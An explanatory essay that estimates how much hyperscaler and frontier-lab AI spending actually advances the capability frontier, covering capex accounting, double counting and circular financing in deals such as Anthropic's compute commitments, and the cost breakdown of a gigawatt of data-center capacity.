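# How much of AI spending advances the capability frontier

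## What does AI spending include, and when does it advance the frontier?

Companies' spending on artificial intelligence includes chips, data centers, electricity and researchers' pay. The totals in news reports usually cover only the capital expenditure (capex) of a few hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers. Capex is the money a firm spends in a period on assets that last for years, such as chips, servers and buildings. Most tallies include four hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

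The four spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint (2026). They spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the quarter at over $210 billion and the first nine months of the year at over $515 billion. Such small differences arise partly because Fitzgerald counts finance leases, long contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, which other tallies may leave out. For all of 2026, he adds up the companies' own guidance to between $720 and $740 billion, while Business Standard puts the figure close to $750 billion. In January the same guidance totaled a little over $640 billion. Fitzgerald thinks spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, and Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for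 the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

One could reasonably infer from figures like these that surging spending is making AI systems improve faster, and that transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did) should therefore arrive sooner. Spending buys compute, meaning processing capacity for AI, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the growth of compute as the key physical trend behind progress at the capability frontier, the best performance that any existing AI system reaches on a broad range of tasks.

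But a dollar advances the frontier in this way only if it buys compute, a company that builds frontier models gets to use that compute, and the company uses it to make better models. A great deal of AI spending fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Money, chips and time

Capex differs from operating expense, which covers running costs such as salaries, electricity and rented compute that a company charges to the period in which they arise. A company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use the machine, and the yearly charge against its profit, called depreciation, is also an operating expense. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers between seven and 40. A $60,000 server with a six-year life therefore adds $60,000 to capex once and then $10,000 to operating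 expense in each of six years.

When capex rises fast, it far exceeds depreciation. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Alphabet reported capex of $91.4 billion for 2025 and depreciation of only $21.1 billion, up from $15.3 billion in 2024. Most of the cost of the new machines had not yet appeared in the profit and loss account.

Research spending can appear as capex or as operating expense. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet made an operating loss of $7.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on "Alphabet-level activities", mainly because of AI research and development. This research and development is an operating expense, but part of it is probably depreciation on chips that Alphabet had already reported as capex, so adding the two risks counting the same chips twice.

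Capex is also a yearly flow, while AI companies train and run their models on the stock of working chips they have accumulated. Suppose a firm buys 100,000 identical chips a year and keeps each one for six years. Its spending is flat, yet its stock grows from 100,000 chips to 600,000 over that period. Epoch AI points out that the industry's stock could likewise keep growing for years without any rise in capex. When spending jumps, the stock grows by a smaller percentage at first. If the firm has 300,000 chips and doubles its purchases to 200,000, it ends the year with 500,000 chips instead of 400,000, so doubling its spending gives it 25 percent more compute.

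AI spending also takes time to become usable computing capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, although Epoch AI says this had fallen to weeks by the end of that year. Data centers take much longer to build. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on the company's call that its ability to meet demand in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years.

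AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of one H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, and a chip with twice that peak speed counts as two. Analysts can then add up Nvidia's chips, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, it measures capacity rather than use, so a chip that is idle half the day counts in full. The unit doesn't measure spending either, which can rise without adding capacity. Mint reported in April 2026 that Microsoft's chief financial officer attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to higher component prices.

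The owner of a chip is often not its user, so a list of chip buyers is a poor guide to who is training what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The chips appear in the providers' capex and the rent appears in the developers' operating expenses, and headline totals may include both. Google and Meta mostly own the chips they use, but Meta has signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Alphabet also uses outside cloud capacity, according to CNA. Even competitors rent to each other. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data center, Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

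The last distinction is between training and inference. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers (parameters) until it performs better. Inference means running an existing model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Early in 2026, by Alphabet's count, Google's models were handling over 10 billion tokens (short chunks of text) a minute for customers using its programming interface, and all of that was inference.

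AI compute can be divided into research compute, which covers everything that goes into developing models, and the compute that serves users. This is a better way to identify spending that advances the frontier than separating training from inference, because developers also do a lot of inference in the course of research. They run existing models to write synthetic data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each of which is inference, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model.

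### What the totals contain

On the Alphabet call, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said the company's capex is for frontier model development by Google DeepMind, improvements for users and advertisers in Google's own services, meeting demand from cloud customers, and investments in "Other Bets", a group that includes the self-driving car company Waymo. Only the DeepMind item is plainly about the frontier, and she gave no dollar amounts for any of them.

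Serving chatbots and other AI products to the public uses some of the capacity. Google's Gemini app had over 750 million monthly users at the start of 2026. Meta told investors that its new model, Muse, is "very compute-intensive to run" (quoted by Fitzgerald) and that it hopes to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

The hyperscalers other than Meta also resell capacity to businesses. In a statement quoted by Epoch AI, Google said it expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Some of that compute may still advance the frontier, because Google's cloud customers include leading AI laboratories as well as banks and carmakers, and rival laboratories may use it to train their next models.

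Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and advertisements a person sees, account for more AI spending than a newcomer might expect. Meta's are large models that use the transformer, the same basic design as in chatbots. Epoch AI reports that time spent on Facebook rose by 5 percent in a year, and time on Instagram videos by 30 percent, and that Meta credited much of this to AI recommendations. Business Standard (2026) observed in April that Meta, unlike Google, sold no cloud computing, so advertising has to fund much of its AI spending. Spending on recommender systems does little to produce a more capable general model, although the techniques may carry over to some extent.

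Another category is ordinary cloud computing, which includes storage, databases, networks and the processors that run company websites. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers who invest in AI also buy more of these core services, so the AI boom raises this spending too.

Amazon's total is the most mixed of the four. When Amazon (2026) announced plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026, it cited AI, chips, robotics and low earth orbit satellites. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the plan has since risen to $220 billion. TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion* adds renewable energy and logistics infrastructure, such as warehouses. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion (65 percent) went to its cloud division, Amazon Web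 Services (AWS), and $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company. His text gives the AWS share as 73 percent, which doesn't match his dollar amounts.

Even the money spent on AI infrastructure pays for land, buildings and cooling equipment as well as chips, and the proportions need to be considered separately.

The usual four-company total is too broad, but it also leaves out some relevant spending. It excludes Oracle. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the other four and gets $230.4 billion for the latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That earlier five-company figure is lower than the $113 billion that Business Standard gives for four of the companies, so the two counts must define capital spending differently. The four-company total also excludes SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, which planned to invest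 $88.1 billion in 2026 according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Researchers' salaries are excluded too, because they are operating expenses.

### Three ways to measure the frontier's part

How much AI spending advances the frontier depends on what counts as advancing it. Three measures of different breadth are useful, and all concern frontier developers, the companies or divisions that train models at or near the frontier. The main frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

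| Measure | What it counts, as a part of world AI compute | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer share | Everything frontier developers use, for any purpose | How much of the build-out do these companies command? |
| Research share | What they use to develop models: experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final training runs | How much of it works toward more capable models? |
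| Final-run share | Only the training that directly produces released models | How much of it goes into the models people can use? |

Spending on ChatGPT's answers to the public counts only toward the developer share. Spending on Anthropic's failed experiments and on models it trains but never releases counts toward the developer and research shares, but not the final-run share.

Each measure is part of the one above it. If *D* is the developer share, *r* is the fraction of the developers' compute that goes to research, and *f* is the fraction of research compute that goes into final training runs, then the research share is *D* × *r* and the final-run share is *D* × *r* × *f*. If an estimate of *D* is a fifth too high, both of these shares will also be a fifth too high, before counting any errors in *r* and *f*.

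The research share fits the argument about acceleration best. The final-run share is too strict, because a developer learns how to set up a final run from the many experiments before it, including the ones that fail. The developer share overstates research, but it shows how much compute these companies could turn to research and how much room they have left to grow by taking capacity from other users. Someone could accurately quote the final-run share to make the boom look wasteful, or the developer share to make it look momentous.

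The boundaries of all three are unclear. For example, Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't operate the machines, and Epoch AI says it is debatable whether this compute counts as OpenAI's. At Google and Meta, frontier work overlaps with work on search, advertising and recommendations.

### The average dollar and the next dollar

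All three measures are averages. They describe how the companies divide their existing compute, which can differ a lot from where an additional dollar would go. If a company spends $100 billion, including $10 billion on frontier research, its average research share is 10 percent. If it then raises another $5 billion, the research share of the new money is 100 percent if it buys a research cluster and zero if it buys warehouses.

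Amazon shows how hard it is to tell from public accounts what share of the growth in spending goes to AI. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that its yearly purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion, and said that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence." This suggests that AI makes up a much larger share of the new spending than of the old. But Fitzgerald's growth rates for the third quarter imply that AWS accounted for only about 60 percent of the rise on a year earlier, slightly less than its 65 percent share of the total. Both can be true if most of the growth inside AWS is AI or if other divisions are buying AI equipment too, but the accounts don't show whether either is the case.

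Knowing where the next dollar goes would still not show how much it advances the frontier, because the supply of chips is limited. Pichai expected Alphabet to remain short of capacity throughout 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent early that year. Some of the extra money therefore raises prices, and some takes chips away from other buyers. If Anthropic outbids an advertising company, frontier developers gain compute without any increase in the world's stock. But frontier developers as a group gain nothing if Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, another frontier developer, up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data center, Colossus 2. The next dollar of research may also achieve less than the average one, since developers presumably run their most promising experiments first.

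The research share alone therefore can't show whether the boom has much effect on the frontier or whether more money would speed it up. How fast the share is changing also matters. According to Ashkenazi, Alphabet first decides how much to invest in total and then allocates the money across the company. If Alphabet cut its budget by a tenth, DeepMind might lose a tenth of its new compute, much more, or none, depending on which projects Alphabet dropped.

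## How much of the headline total is counted more than once?

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer uses the money to rent compute from the same cloud company, which spends $10 billion on chips to provide it. Four figures can now appear in the news: a $10 billion funding round, $10 billion of cloud revenue, $10 billion of capex and $10 billion of chip sales. Adding them up gives $40 billion of AI spending, but the only new equipment is $10 billion worth of chips.

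This is double counting, which means adding up payments at several stages of one supply chain as if each were separate spending. National statisticians avoid it by counting only final purchases, since the price of bread already includes the flour and the price of flour includes the wheat. In the example, the final purchase is the cloud company's purchase of chips, so the correct total for hardware is $10 billion. The funding round only gives the developer money to pay the rent, the rent pays for the use of those same chips, and the chip maker's sales and the cloud company's capex are two records of the same purchase. Electricity and researchers' pay are separate costs that an analyst can add.

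The cloud company has paid out $20 billion and received $10 billion back in rent, so it has $10 billion less cash but owns the chips and a stake in the developer. The developer has no more cash than it started with but has used the chips, so in effect it has paid for compute with its shares. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy from that supplier. An analyst can correct double counting with arithmetic, but circular financing is harder to correct for because nobody can observe how much compute the developer would have rented without its supplier's money.

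### How totals become inflated

Funding figures can count the same money twice even before anyone adds capex to them. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven of its suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC Partners. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Google was exercising an option from an earlier financing agreement and AMD was meeting part of a commitment it made in July. A year earlier, Nvidia had disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that its purchase is linked to that agreement. So at least $12.5 billion of the $26 billion,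 and perhaps $22.5 billion, came from earlier promises.

Another error is to read a multi-year commitment as annual spending. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is more than the four largest hyperscalers combined plan to spend in 2026, but only $70.7 billion, about 8 percent, falls due in the 12 months after September 30. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

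Analysts can also count one data center twice, as its owner's capex and as its tenant's contract. Say the cloud company in the example buys its $10 billion of chips and rents them out for five years at $3 billion a year. The contract is worth $15 billion, and adding it to the capex gives $25 billion for one set of machines. But $10 billion of the rent pays for chips already in the capex figure, so only the remaining $5 billion, which covers electricity, staff, interest and profit, is additional.

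The same contract can appear a third time in the owner's backlog, the money customers have committed to pay in the future. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic's commitment to Amazon equals about 19 percent of Amazon Web Services' $578 billion backlog. When chips are bought with borrowed money, the same chips can be counted as debt, as chip sales and as Anthropic's lease obligations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom guarantees debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October.

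Market forecasts can be too broad as well. In September 2025 Gartner, a research firm, forecast that world AI spending would pass $2 trillion in 2026. The forecast included almost $400 billion for smartphones that can run generative AI and more than $140 billion for AI-capable PCs, together over a quarter of the total. It counted the full price of each phone, even if the buyer was replacing a worn-out one. Gartner also listed AI chips and AI servers separately, so it counted some chips twice unless it subtracted their value from the server figure.

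### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is the most detailed account so far of what a frontier developer owes its suppliers, but reporters who read the first version in October came up with different totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and the total at up to $750 billion including chip leases. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the deals Anthropic names and gets $782 to $807 billion.

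Anthropic then published its own total, $895.4 billion, in its November 2 amendment, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This is higher than the press tallies, even though they include two deals that it doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the total excludes $125 to $150 billion of Google chips and more than $20 billion of AMD hardware because neither deal has a fixed dollar amount. Without those two, the named deals came to about $644 billion at the time. The other $250 billion or so must be interest on leases, deals that Anthropic doesn't describe, or both. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the internet infrastructure company Akamai, for example, but *Adding it Up: Four of Eighteen Ties Are Named on Both Sides* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports a commitment to it of about $11.6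 billion, known from Akamai's side.

The table below uses the terms Tom's Hardware compiled, with later amounts from Sean for Google and from Cape Fear Advisors for Microsoft and Broadcom.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google that it fails to remedy |
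| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon that it fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent (earlier $161.2 billion) | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
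| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time; otherwise only for breach or missed delivery |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD that it fails to remedy |
| Google and others (future chips) | $125 to $150 billion | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on capacity and deployment conditions |

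The Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts are minimums that Anthropic owes however little compute it uses, while the SpaceXAI and Nscale amounts are upper limits and the figure for future Google chips is an estimate. The Amazon contract, for example, has a "true-up" clause that requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, also objects to adding these amounts up, because the total isn't what Anthropic must pay regardless of use. The reason for the $36 billion drop in Broadcom's rent is unclear.

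The three cloud minimums total $278.5 billion, less than a third of the full $900.9 billion. Using a slightly lower minimum for Microsoft, Sean calculates that they come to about $34 billion a year when spread over the length of each contract. Anthropic can spend more than the minimums, and its bills will rise as suppliers deliver capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

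### The suppliers' investments in Anthropic

By the October filing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, while Google had invested about $23 billion and committed $20 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. The $10 billion that Google put in alongside the public offering is part of its $20 billion commitment.

Amazon's remaining $15 billion closely resembles the invented example. Zinner reports that it becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones in its commercial agreements with Amazon. Google's further financing depends partly on revenue targets and partly on conditions in compute agreements with other companies. Broadcom goes further and offers Anthropic a credit line specifically for paying Broadcom's rent. Anthropic can draw up to $77 billion from these three suppliers in notes that convert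 into shares. Subtracting Amazon's $15 billion and Google's $20 billion would leave about $42 billion from Broadcom.

Still, the investments are much smaller than the purchases. If Anthropic received everything Amazon has promised and spent all of Amazon's money on Amazon's cloud, that would cover $33 billion of at least $110 billion in purchases, or 30 percent at most. The same calculation for Google gives about 35 percent. Anthropic has to get the rest elsewhere, so the suppliers can't be funding all of their own sales.

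The value of a stake is another separate figure, and it doesn't measure spending on chips. Amazon carries its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, as Cape Fear Advisors points out. Most of this is a paper gain from Anthropic's rising valuation. Amazon values its Anthropic convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic records the same notes at $130.5 billion.

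### The Colossus rental

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic looks like an ordinary rental, and SpaceX is not among the seven suppliers that bought stock in the offering, but the deal is still easy to miscount. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes agreements from May 2026 under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in the Colossus and Colossus II data centers. Either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Payments at the full rate from July 2026 would total about $44 billion.

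By October the arrangement had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to deliver all the capacity in December, after which the payments would be about $3.1 billion a month. But Zinner notes that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. If both agreements ended around the middle of 2027, Anthropic would have paid $21.7 billion for seven months at the full rate, plus whatever it paid before December. So perhaps a fifth of the headline total is a firm commitment.

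SpaceX's capex already includes the chips it has bought, and will include the others when it buys them. Adding Anthropic's $120.5 billion in rent to the $88.1 billion that SpaceX planned to invest in 2026 would give a meaningless total of $208.6 billion, because it would combine one year's purchases with several years of rent, some of it for the same machines. Colossus 1 was already running, so renting it added no chips to the world's stock. The rent may help SpaceX buy more chips later, but those purchases will appear in its capex.

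### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

The best-known case of circular financing was a plan by Nvidia and OpenAI. In September 2025 they announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into operation. (Data centers are often measured by their electric power, and ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.) The letter wasn't binding, and Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round of February 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said soon afterwards that the $100 billion investment probably wouldn't happen. Anyone who had added $100 billion to the AI spending total in 2025 would later have had to subtract most of it.

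AMD gave OpenAI an incentive in shares instead of cash. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD issued it a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI could buy the shares in portions that depended on how many chips it had deployed and how far AMD's share price had risen. At an illustrative share price of $200, the full warrant would be worth $32 billion. The warrant works like a rebate that lowers the real price OpenAI pays for its chips, so it shouldn't be counted as extra investment in AI. In a more conventional 2026 deal, AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside a hardware agreement that may exceed $20 billion, so up to a quarter of the expected purchase price could come from AMD itself.

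OpenAI's contract with Oracle involves no comparable investment. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. This averages $60 billion a year, and Oracle has to build the data centers and buy the chips before OpenAI can use them. A five-company capex total that includes Oracle will therefore already include the cost of those machines. Adding OpenAI's contract to that total would count both Oracle's spending on the machines and OpenAI's payments to use them.

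### Is the demand real?

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, wrote that true end demand for AI was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all customers. If he was right, the boom would be largely an illusion, since companies would be lending each other the money to buy each other's products. Nvidia defended itself in a memo to analysts that month, arguing that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money from others.

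Anthropic's accounts are a fairly good test of Burry's claim, because Anthropic has taken so much money from its suppliers. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures in the newsletter thezvi. It had therefore used a net $9.4 billion since its founding. Yet it had spent over $16 billion on compute in the previous 18 months alone, $7.3 billion in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers must have paid for much of that compute, and most of the money suppliers had invested had not yet gone back to them.

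Some of the revenue is circular too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic, also buy its models for their own use or products. Their cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but they mostly pass on payments from other businesses. Anthropic doesn't name its five largest customers, which account for about a quarter of its revenue, so it's hard to know how much of the demand comes from its suppliers.

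The public offering was another source of outside money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, and the suppliers' $26 billion came on top of this. They therefore supplied about a quarter of the new capital. (None of this money should be added to AI spending, since Anthropic will spend much of it on compute that someone will count later.)

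This evidence is strong against the claim that demand is an illusion, at least for Anthropic up to the middle of 2026. We can infer much less from it about the commitments now coming due. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the following 12 months. That is slightly more than it would take in over a year at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and it also has to pay its staff and everyone else. Kahn stresses the mismatch between these commitments and the customers, many of whom can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth rate by a year could bankrupt the company. According to EconoTimes, he plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that the company can still pay if demand disappoints.

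Critics are also right that easy credit can inflate orders. A developer will probably order more if its supplier lends to it on easy terms than if it has to use a bank loan. Amazon's notes to Anthropic, for example, carry no interest, whereas Anthropic would have to pay interest to borrow the same money on the open market, where thezvi reports that its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. The extra orders raise the supplier's reported sales or backlog, and its shareholders may mistake the effect of cheap credit for stronger demand. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Financial Express, takes the suppliers' stakes as a good sign, because the companies that sell Anthropic its chips and host its models will all have an interest in its success. This reasoning seems to me weak at best, because a supplier can gain from an investment that supports its own sales even when it has doubts about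 the customer.

The deals also concentrate risk. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with each supplier to that supplier's revenue. The contract equals 1.5 percent of revenue at Amazon, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 4.1 percent at Alphabet, but 39 percent at Broadcom and Akamai, 63 percent at SpaceX and about 23 times current revenue at Nscale. If Anthropic cut back sharply, Amazon could absorb the lost rent, though its stake in Anthropic would also lose value, while Nscale might not survive. Broadcom would be exposed as landlord, shareholder and guarantor of the debt behind some of the chips.

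Even then, the chips would still exist. Another company could rent them, probably for less, and use them to train models. Circular financing therefore matters a great deal for whether the spending can continue, but chips bought with a supplier's money train models as well as any others.

### Which totals are safe to use

Calculating the share of AI spending that advances the frontier requires a total that includes each machine once. For a share of compute, the safest denominator is the world's stock of working AI chips. This stock includes each chip once, even though the chip may pass through several companies' accounts, and funding rounds and long contracts don't add to it.

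The best total for calculating a share of spending is a year's purchases of AI hardware and data centers, counted when the owner buys them. The hyperscalers' capex is a reasonable starting point. It includes a lot besides AI, but relatively little double counting, because each company mainly reports its own purchases. Finance leases are an exception. If Meta leased servers from Google this way, both companies could include them in capex. The hyperscalers' total also leaves out chips owned by smaller cloud companies or by entities set up to borrow money and rent chips to Anthropic. An analyst could use chip makers' sales instead, which include those chips, but adding these sales to capex would count the hyperscalers' chips twice.

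Funding rounds, stake values, backlogs, multi-year commitments and market forecasts that include phones are all unsuitable as denominators. A developer's yearly compute bill is more useful, but it should be compared with other compute bills. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, and the four hyperscalers' capex was $207 billion. The first figure is a running cost that includes electricity and the compute owners' profit, while the second is the price of new assets, so the ratio of just under 5 percent is not Anthropic's share of the build-out. Rijo also reports that $5 billion of Anthropic's bill went on short-term compute, which cost much more than the same capacity under its long contracts, so even a correct share of the money would overstate Anthropic's share of the chips.

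## How much of a data-center dollar buys AI chips?

Most of the hyperscalers' capex goes into data centers, and a data center needs a lot besides AI chips. The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory. Switches and cables connect the servers, and the building supplies power and removes heat. Analysts usually estimate these costs per gigawatt of capacity.

### The cost of one gigawatt

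The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of data-center capacity costs about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The estimate is for data centers that use Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack (cabinet) of servers with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The table applies Bernstein's percentages to the $35 billion, and the last row is the remainder.

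| Item | Part of the total | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Storage | 1 to 1.5% | $0.4 to $0.5 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Electrical and mechanical equipment | Almost a third | About $11.5 billion |
| Building, land and everything else | Roughly a tenth | About $4 billion |

The electrical and mechanical equipment includes generators and turbines (6 percent of the total), transformers (5 percent) and backup power supplies (4 percent). The same row probably also includes cooling, which is another 4 percent.

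Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. Much of the gap between this estimate and Bernstein's seems to come from different definitions of a gigawatt. A site needs about 1.3 times as much power as its servers, mainly because of cooling, so Epoch AI's figure is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Bernstein's numbers imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 170 kilowatts per rack. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* says that a GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so Bernstein is probably counting total site power. On that basis, the two estimates are only about $5 billion apart.

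Data centers for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips will cost more. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A one-gigawatt site would hold around 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so the racks would cost $32.4 billion, or 69 percent of the total. At Morgan Stanley's price of about $8 million per rack, reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, they would cost $28.5 billion. Nvidia's 2025 estimate was higher, at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, although Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating more expensive chips. A more expensive gigawatt can still be better value if the new chips provide enough extra computing power.

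Cost estimates for the facility without its computing equipment vary less. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a 400-megawatt American data center at about $4 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Groww's estimate for 2026 is $11.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's $14 billion.

### Why estimates of the chip share differ

Chips account for anywhere from 3 percent to almost 70 percent of a data center's cost, depending on what counts as a chip. Bernstein calculates that the foundry, which makes the GPUs to Nvidia's design, receives 2.5 to 3 percent of the total, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. The finished GPUs, at the price Nvidia charges, make up 39 percent. Adding CPUs, storage and networking raises the share to about 56 percent. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* (2025) puts full servers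 at roughly 60 percent, and all computing equipment makes up 68 percent of Epoch AI's $44 billion total.

The 39 percent is the right figure to compare with chip makers' sales. The share spent on all computing equipment is more useful for working out what it costs to add compute, because a GPU can't train a model without a server and a network.

### Chips need replacing sooner than buildings

All these percentages are for the day a data center opens. If the equipment lasts six years and the facility 18, the owner buys equipment three times over the facility's life. At Epoch AI's prices, and if replacement equipment costs the same as the original, the owner spends $90 billion on equipment and $14 billion on the facility. The equipment's share is then 87 percent, compared with 68 percent on opening day.

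This calculation ignores the cost of tying up money for years, which matters more for the facility because its owner takes longer to recover the investment. Economists account for that cost by converting an upfront cost into equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage. If an asset costs *C*, lasts *n* years and must earn a yearly return of *i*, the yearly payment is *C* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*). At a 10 percent return, equipment that costs $30 billion and lasts six years costs $6.9 billion a year. The table below uses the same return and Epoch AI's upfront costs of $30 billion and $14 billion.

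| Life of equipment | Life of facility | Yearly cost of equipment | Yearly cost of facility | Equipment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 15 years | $6.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 79% |
| 6 years | 25 years | $6.9 billion | $1.5 billion | 82% |
| 3 years | 15 years | $12.1 billion | $1.8 billion | 87% |

If GPUs are two thirds of the equipment cost, as Bernstein estimates, they make up about 46 percent of the upfront cost and 53 percent of the yearly cost in the first row.

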